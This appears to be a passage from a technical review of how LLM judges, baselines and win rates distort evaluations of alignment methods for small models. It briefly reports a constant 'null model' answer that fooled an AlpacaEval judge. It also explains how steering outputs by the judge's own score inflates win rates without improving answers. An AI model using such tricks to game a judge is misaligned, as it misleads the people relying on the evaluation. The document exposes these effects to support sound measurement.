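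Fine-tuning doesn't always cause leakage. For students trained on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B outputs, the average leakage score was −0.1% when the student was Mistral-7B and 1.7% when it was Qwen2.5-14B. Within the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, the smallest students had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features that recur in the training data.

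Telling a judge to be impartial doesn't remove its bias towards related models. In a separate test on pairs with human labels, GPT-4 made more mistakes in favour of related models such as Vicuna than against them, and the gap between the two error rates was 17.8 points. When GPT-4 was told to be impartial, the gap was 18.3 points. Correcting its scores with another set of labelled comparisons reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but that requires the human ratings that model judges are supposed to replace.

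### Style and formatting

Style bias is a judge's preference for a certain tone or layout regardless of content. It can outweigh correctness. For example, GPT-4 mostly chose a conversational model's solutions over those of a far more accurate maths model. Style also seems to explain much of self-preference and preference leakage.

Li and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers without changing their meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic habits, and to 9.8% when it removed formatting. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, which lowered the self-preference of the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The bias apparently doesn't depend on the judges recognizing whose answers they are reading. When Li and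 colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing, whereas a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

Many training-free methods, including URIAL and SDA, change these features. The changes may really help the user, but judges with different preferences may rate the size of the improvement differently.

### The case for using judges

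Human judges are slow and disagree with each other. At two minutes per comparison, one person would need about 27 hours to compare responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and testing ten steering strengths would take ten such runs. A model judge can finish each run in minutes.

Judges can also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models checked whether answers to professional questions met specific criteria. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Checking a specific criterion is easier than choosing the better of two open-ended answers, but the pattern is similar on AlpacaEval. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) reports 69.2% agreement with human annotators for GPT-4 and 69.1% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct,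 compared with 65.7% for a single annotator.

The result for Llama is useful now that OpenAI has withdrawn AlpacaEval's default judge, because researchers can keep using weights they have already downloaded. Open judges may also be more repeatable. Yorke cites research that found no variation between runs when open judges ran locally at temperature 0.

Win totals are fairly repeatable, even with hosted judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges ten times on the same pair of models. The verdict varied on about 21% of items for one judge and 7.5% for the other, but the same model won overall every time, with the two models in either order. Judges are therefore much better at detecting a large average difference than at identifying which individual answers a method improved.

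### When the method and the judge share a score

A high win rate doesn't always mean that a model has answered the questions. Tsai and colleagues cite research on "null models" in which a constant answer, unrelated to any prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training-free methods aren't normally designed to deceive a judge, but many select or steer answers by a score. If the judge uses the same score, or one with similar errors, the win rate will rise even if the answers don't improve.

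Suppose a program writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A judge that uses the same score then compares this draft with a new one from the same program. Each of the 17 drafts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the selected draft wins 16 times out of 17, or 94%, even if the score has nothing to do with quality.

An unrelated judge gives a different result. In this invented example, its errors are independent of the selection score and vary as much as draft quality does.

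| Share of the variation in the selection score that reflects quality | Win rate with the same score as judge | Win rate with an unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 50% |
| Half | 94% | 74% |
| All | 94% | 83% |

Real cases are usually less extreme, because the method and the judge seldom use exactly the same score. SDA and RIDE come close, since each used the same GPT model in its method and as the judge. The connection can also be indirect. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on that dataset may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

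Two training studies suggest how much the choice of judge could matter. Yao and colleagues used several copies of Qwen3-8B to choose DMAPO's training data, then tested whether various trained models had moved towards the answers that Qwen rated highly. The version trained with SimPO beat the original model in 87.6% of these comparisons, but scored lower on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o was the judge (7.23 against 7.41). DMAPO scored 90.7% on the Qwen test, but Yao and colleagues rightly say that this isn't independent evidence and rely on GPT-4o and Claude instead.

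Tsai and colleagues changed the model that rated the training answers but kept GPT-4o as the judge. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o by 13.6 points when GPT-4o rated the answers and by 8.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B did. The difference could mean that GPT-4o rates more accurately, or that as a judge it favors answers fitted to its own preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o was the judge in both cases.

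To test whether a gain depends on the judge, a researcher can keep the answers fixed and change the judge. The new judge should come from another developer and should have had no part in writing examples, scoring drafts or choosing settings. If the gain shrinks a lot, part of it probably came from using the same judge in both the method and the evaluation. If the gain stays the same, the two judges may still share a bias, such as one toward long answers, so people should also rate a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them.

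A human evaluation doesn't need many comparisons if the claimed gain is large. About 200 comparisons without ties give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% over the untreated model, while detecting a true win rate of 55% with the same probability would take nearly 800. Alignment-aware decoding is one of the few methods here that was tested with human raters, and its lead over greedy decoding was much smaller with them than with GPT-4.

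## How much does a win rate change with the baseline?

A win rate changes with the baseline, even when the judge is the same. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 62.2% of comparisons against one version of GPT-4 and 35.5% against GPT-4o on the same prompts. The baseline also affects how large an improvement looks, so a gain in points means little without the baseline's name and the model's starting win rate.

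### One improvement, several percentages

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns paired comparisons into a strength s for each competitor. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The probability of a win, P, depends only on the difference between the two strengths (*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, 2026). That difference equals the log-odds of a win, ln(P / (1 − P)). Elo ratings use the same formula on another scale, where a difference of 1 in strength is about 174 rating points.

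Suppose a method raises a small model's strength by 0.3. The effect on its win rate depends on where it started:

| Baseline | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger | 5.0% | 6.6% | 1.6 | 33% |
| Stronger | 20.0% | 25.2% | 5.2 | 26% |
| Equal to the untreated model | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 | 15% |
| Much weaker | 95.0% | 96.2% | 1.2 | 1% |

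A researcher could truthfully report this improvement as a gain of 1.6 points, a gain of 7.4 points, "33% better", or a net win rate of 14.9% over the untreated model.

The baseline also affects whether the gain is distinguishable from chance. With 805 prompts and a clear winner on each, the 1.6-point gain is about 1.4 times its standard error, and the 7.4-point gain is 3 times its standard error.

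Log-odds make gains from different starting points easier to compare. Weak-to-strong search raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 27.2%, a gain of 0.23 in log-odds, which would give a win rate of about 56% over the untreated model. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's win rate by only 1.3 points, from 1.61% to 2.88%, but this is a gain of 0.59 in log-odds and would give about 64%. The second estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few wins, and the range compatible with them is 48% to 78%.

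These conversions are rough because the Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, while a language model may be good at writing letters and poor at writing code.

### Opponents in actual use

AlpacaEval's first version used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as its baseline, and version 2.0 replaced it with GPT-4 Preview 1106. Other studies use GPT-4o or the model they started from. The table gives some results for small instruct models before the tested method was applied.

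| Opponent | Small model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 Preview 1106 | Zephyr-7B-alpha | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4-0613 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.5% | 31.7% |
| The untreated model itself | Any | 50% by definition | 50% by definition |

The 0.5B Qwen model's raw score against text-davinci-003 is close to that of a Llama model 16 times its size against GPT-4o. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) report the Qwen result in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. The best of the eight training methods they tested raised the model's score to 36.0%, or 17.1% with length control. Someone who saw only "36% on AlpacaEval" might think the model was much stronger.

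A strong baseline has the opposite problem, because weak models all score near the bottom of the scale. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) gives little weight to its AlpacaEval 2.0 results because its fine-tuned models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were too close to tell the models apart.

If each trained model is compared with its own starting model, every model has a different opponent. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, trained four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with its untrained version, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Across their own training methods and the existing ones they tested, the trained models won between 48.6% and 94.8% of these comparisons. With one method, a 3B Llama model won 94.8% and an 8B one won 55.3%. The 3B model isn't necessarily better, since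 each figure measures only the improvement over that model's starting point. A base model is also an easy opponent, and beating it doesn't show that the trained model would beat the developer's instruct version.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a harder baseline, the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compares its models with both GPT-4 and the fine-tuned starting model. Using both baselines shows how much a method improved a model and roughly how good the result is.

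### The same small models against two opponents

In their study of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a training method, Tsai and colleagues compared every model with two baselines, GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged both comparisons, and each model's answers were the same in both. The table gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

| Model | Against GPT-4-0613 | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
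| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untreated | 62.2% / 49.6% | 35.5% / 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after ordinary DPO | 54.1% / 66.4% | 37.6% / 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DNO | 74.6% / 70.2% | 48.3% / 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for comparison | 67.6% / 55.2% | 39.9% / 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, untreated | 18.7% / 18.4% | 5.5% / 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 after DNO | 37.9% / 38.2% | 18.5% / 18.4% |

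DNO raised Mistral's raw win rate by 19.2 points against GPT-4-0613 and by 13.1 points against GPT-4o. The relative gain was larger against GPT-4o, where the win rate more than tripled, than against GPT-4-0613, where it doubled.

The effect of ordinary DPO on Llama is even less clear. Against GPT-4o, DPO raised the raw win rate by 2.1 points and the length-controlled win rate by 5.3. Against GPT-4-0613, it lowered the raw win rate by 8.1 points but raised the length-controlled win rate by 16.8. All four figures are for the same trained model and the same judge, so a researcher could make DPO look harmful, ineffective or very effective by choosing which figure to report.

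These results also test the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a single strength. If that were true, changing the opponent would shift every model's log-odds of winning by the same amount. For raw win rates, the shifts are similar for untreated Llama (1.09), Llama after DNO (1.15) and the 70B model (1.15), but the shift is larger for untreated Mistral (1.38) and smaller for Llama after DPO (0.67). The difference between Llama's shifts before and after DPO is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the most extreme case among the Llama models.

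The choice of opponent also affects conclusions about how to train. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the training answers instead of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B kept 62% of its length-controlled gain with GPT-4o as the opponent, but only 45% with GPT-4-0613. When Mistral Large rated the answers for Mistral, the model kept 82% of its gain against GPT-4o and slightly more than 100% against GPT-4-0613.

Tsai and colleagues point out that they never compared the trained 8B model directly with the 70B one. The Bradley–Terry model can estimate the result, but the estimate depends on which win rates it uses. The raw win rates against either opponent imply that the 8B model would win about 58% of the time. The length-controlled win rates imply 54% with GPT-4o as the opponent and 66% with GPT-4-0613.

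### What does it mean to beat GPT-4?

A model can beat one version of GPT-4 and lose badly to another, because "GPT-4" can refer to several models of quite different strength. Dubois and colleagues reported that GPT-4-0613 won 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview 1106, or 30.2% with length control. The older GPT-4-0314 won 22.1%, or 35.3% with length control. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small model that wins 62.2% of comparisons with GPT-4-0613 would win about 24% against GPT-4 Preview 1106. This estimate is rough because it combines verdicts from two judges.

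The table lists results from this and earlier sections in which an open model scored above 50% against a version of GPT-4. For the last two rows, we assume that the tests used their default baselines.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Opponent | Version from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untreated | 62.2% | 49.6% | GPT-4-0613 | June 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DNO training | 74.6% | 70.2% | GPT-4-0613 | June 2023 |
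| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 (22B) with TPO, on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 60.5% | 53.4% | GPT-4 Preview 1106 | November 2023 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 (22B) with TPO, on Arena-Hard | 72.2% | Not reported | GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 |

Only the TPO results come from a training-free method, and that model has more than 14 billion parameters. In the first row, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already beat GPT-4-0613 on the raw measure without DNO. A paper could therefore add a training-free method to this model and correctly report that it "beats GPT-4" even if the method contributed nothing.

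All of these opponents are now several generations behind models such as GPT-6 Astra, which edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. None of these results measures the gap between a small model and a current frontier model, but we can use them to estimate how quickly a win rate falls as opponents improve. Llama after DNO is roughly level with GPT-4o on the raw measure. Its expected win rate would be about 23% against an opponent as far above GPT-4o as GPT-4o is above GPT-4-0613, and about 9% if the opponent improved by the same amount again.

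A win on AlpacaEval's mostly short, everyday prompts also says little about maths, programming or long tasks.

### The strongest model is a poor baseline

Benchmark designers often choose a leading model as the baseline. In March 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used their five judges' verdicts on every pairing of 22 models to test whether this is a good choice. With Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts, that made

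231 pairs × 750 prompts × 5 judges = 866,250 comparisons

They treated each of the 22 models in turn as the baseline and ranked the models using only comparisons with that baseline. They then calculated the Kendall correlation of each ranking with the ranking from all pairs and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst baseline on both measures with every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.818 with the full ranking, compared with 0.957 for the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Weak models also tended to make poor baselines, though less consistently. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked low, was among the worst baselines for three judges but better than average for the two GPT-OSS judges.

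The next table shows how much the baseline affected agreement with the human ranking.

| Judge | Correlation with the best baseline | Correlation with the worst baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

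A difference of 0.181 means about 9 more pairs of models in every 100 are in the right order, and 0.305 means about 15 more. When the judges compared all pairs, the gap between the best and worst judge was also 0.181, which the paper's text misprints as 1.81. The paper's results for each judge give somewhat different gaps between baselines, from 0.162 to 0.295, perhaps because verdicts were turned into rankings differently.

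Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Comparing the best and worst of each slightly favours this conclusion, because there are 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger set usually has a wider range. But the standard deviation across baselines, 0.042 to 0.066, is also not far below the roughly 0.07 across judges.

The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With either of the best baselines (Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B), one of the 55 pairs of models was ordered differently from the full ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo Preview, apparently AlpacaEval 2.0's default baseline, six pairs differed, the second-worst result. With Falcon 40B, a weak model, 11 pairs differed.

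This study measures whether a test ranks models correctly, not how large any single win rate should be. It still applies to a paper that measures the gain from one training-free method, because a baseline that can't distinguish two models also can't distinguish a model from its improved version.

### How many prompts does a small gain need?

Extreme baselines do badly because many of their comparisons carry no information. If o3 beats two models on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of the two is better. In this study, o3 beat all its opponents on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

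Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the highest figure. With simple wins and losses, a prompt on which a share q of the models beats the baseline separates about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs, which is at most half, whatever the baseline. The five-level verdicts allow higher figures because they also distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

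The share of prompts whose outcome can change is far smaller when a small model is compared against a strong baseline. If a method raises the model's win rate from 5% to 6.6%, the original and modified versions can have different outcomes on at most 11.6% of prompts, which happens when none of their wins overlap. Both versions lose on at least 88% of prompts.

The researchers also calculated how many prompts a test needs to detect a difference between two models. They used a sign test, which ignores uninformative prompts and counts which model does better on the rest. The total is

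N(total) = N(informative) / I

where I is the share of informative prompts. The figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best baseline (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
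| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70 to 30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60-to-40 split but not a 55-to-45 one. A test that also uses the size of each win still needs about 930 prompts at an average level of informativeness. These tests are one-sided, so they can detect only an improvement. Detecting a decline as well would require more prompts.

With 45% to 61% of prompts informative, a 55-to-45 split corresponds to a gap of at most 4.5 to 6.1 points between the two models' win rates against the baseline. Many of the gains that papers report for training-free methods are smaller.

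More prompts help on average. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 600 prompts, the typical baseline agreed with human rankings nearly as well as the full set of comparisons did. But o3 as a baseline remained far behind even with all 750 prompts. A researcher can avoid such a baseline by running a small trial first. With 10 prompts and at least three models, estimates of how informative each baseline would be had a correlation above 0.86 with the results on the full benchmark.

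A baseline is middling only relative to the models being tested, so a model in the middle of a list that includes o3 may be much too strong a baseline for 3B models.

### When the judge's preferences form a circle

A fixed baseline works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Otherwise, a model's rank depends on the baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AlpacaEval with 20 models. In four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge that picks winners at random.

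Order bias explains some of the non-transitive verdicts. They were more common when the order of the answers affected the judge's choice, but GPT-4 Turbo gave some even when order had no effect. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced order bias but made circular preferences more common.

When the judge saw each pair in both orders, no three models beat one another in a circle over the whole benchmark, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model GPT-4 Turbo should also beat Claude 68% of the time. It actually won 72%. That four-point gap alone could be chance, but it is about as large as the gain from many training-free methods.

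Xu and colleagues also ranked the 20 models 20 times, with a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, while an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two. Chance probably causes some of these changes, since two models with almost equal win rates can easily swap places.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into ratings. With length control, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, which puts about four more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Adding length control to the ordinary AlpacaEval ranking raised the correlation much more, from 0.632 to 0.821. A full tournament requires many comparisons, so they also propose choosing each new model's opponents according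 to its results so far. A model joining a list of 20 would then need about five opponents.

### Comparing a method with its natural rival

A paper on a single method seldom needs a ranking. When a new method has an obvious rival, such as an existing training method it is meant to improve, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing the two directly instead of using a shared baseline. With up to three models, they recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more judgments than comparing all three with an outside baseline. If a ranking is needed, they advise choosing a baseline of middling strength and reporting what share of the prompts was informative.

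The natural baseline for a training-free method is usually the same model without the method, under the same decoding settings. Comparing the two versions directly takes fewer judgments and can detect smaller gains than comparing each with an outside model. In the example with a gain of 0.3 in log-odds, 805 judgments between the two versions would give a win rate of 57.4%, more than four standard errors above 50%. Comparing both versions with a much stronger model would take 1,610 judgments, and their win rates would differ by only 1.4 standard errors.

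Some methods need another baseline besides the untreated model. SDA, for example, should also be compared with the same model given the alignment instruction in its prompt, and a method that starts from a base model should also be compared with the developer's instruct version.
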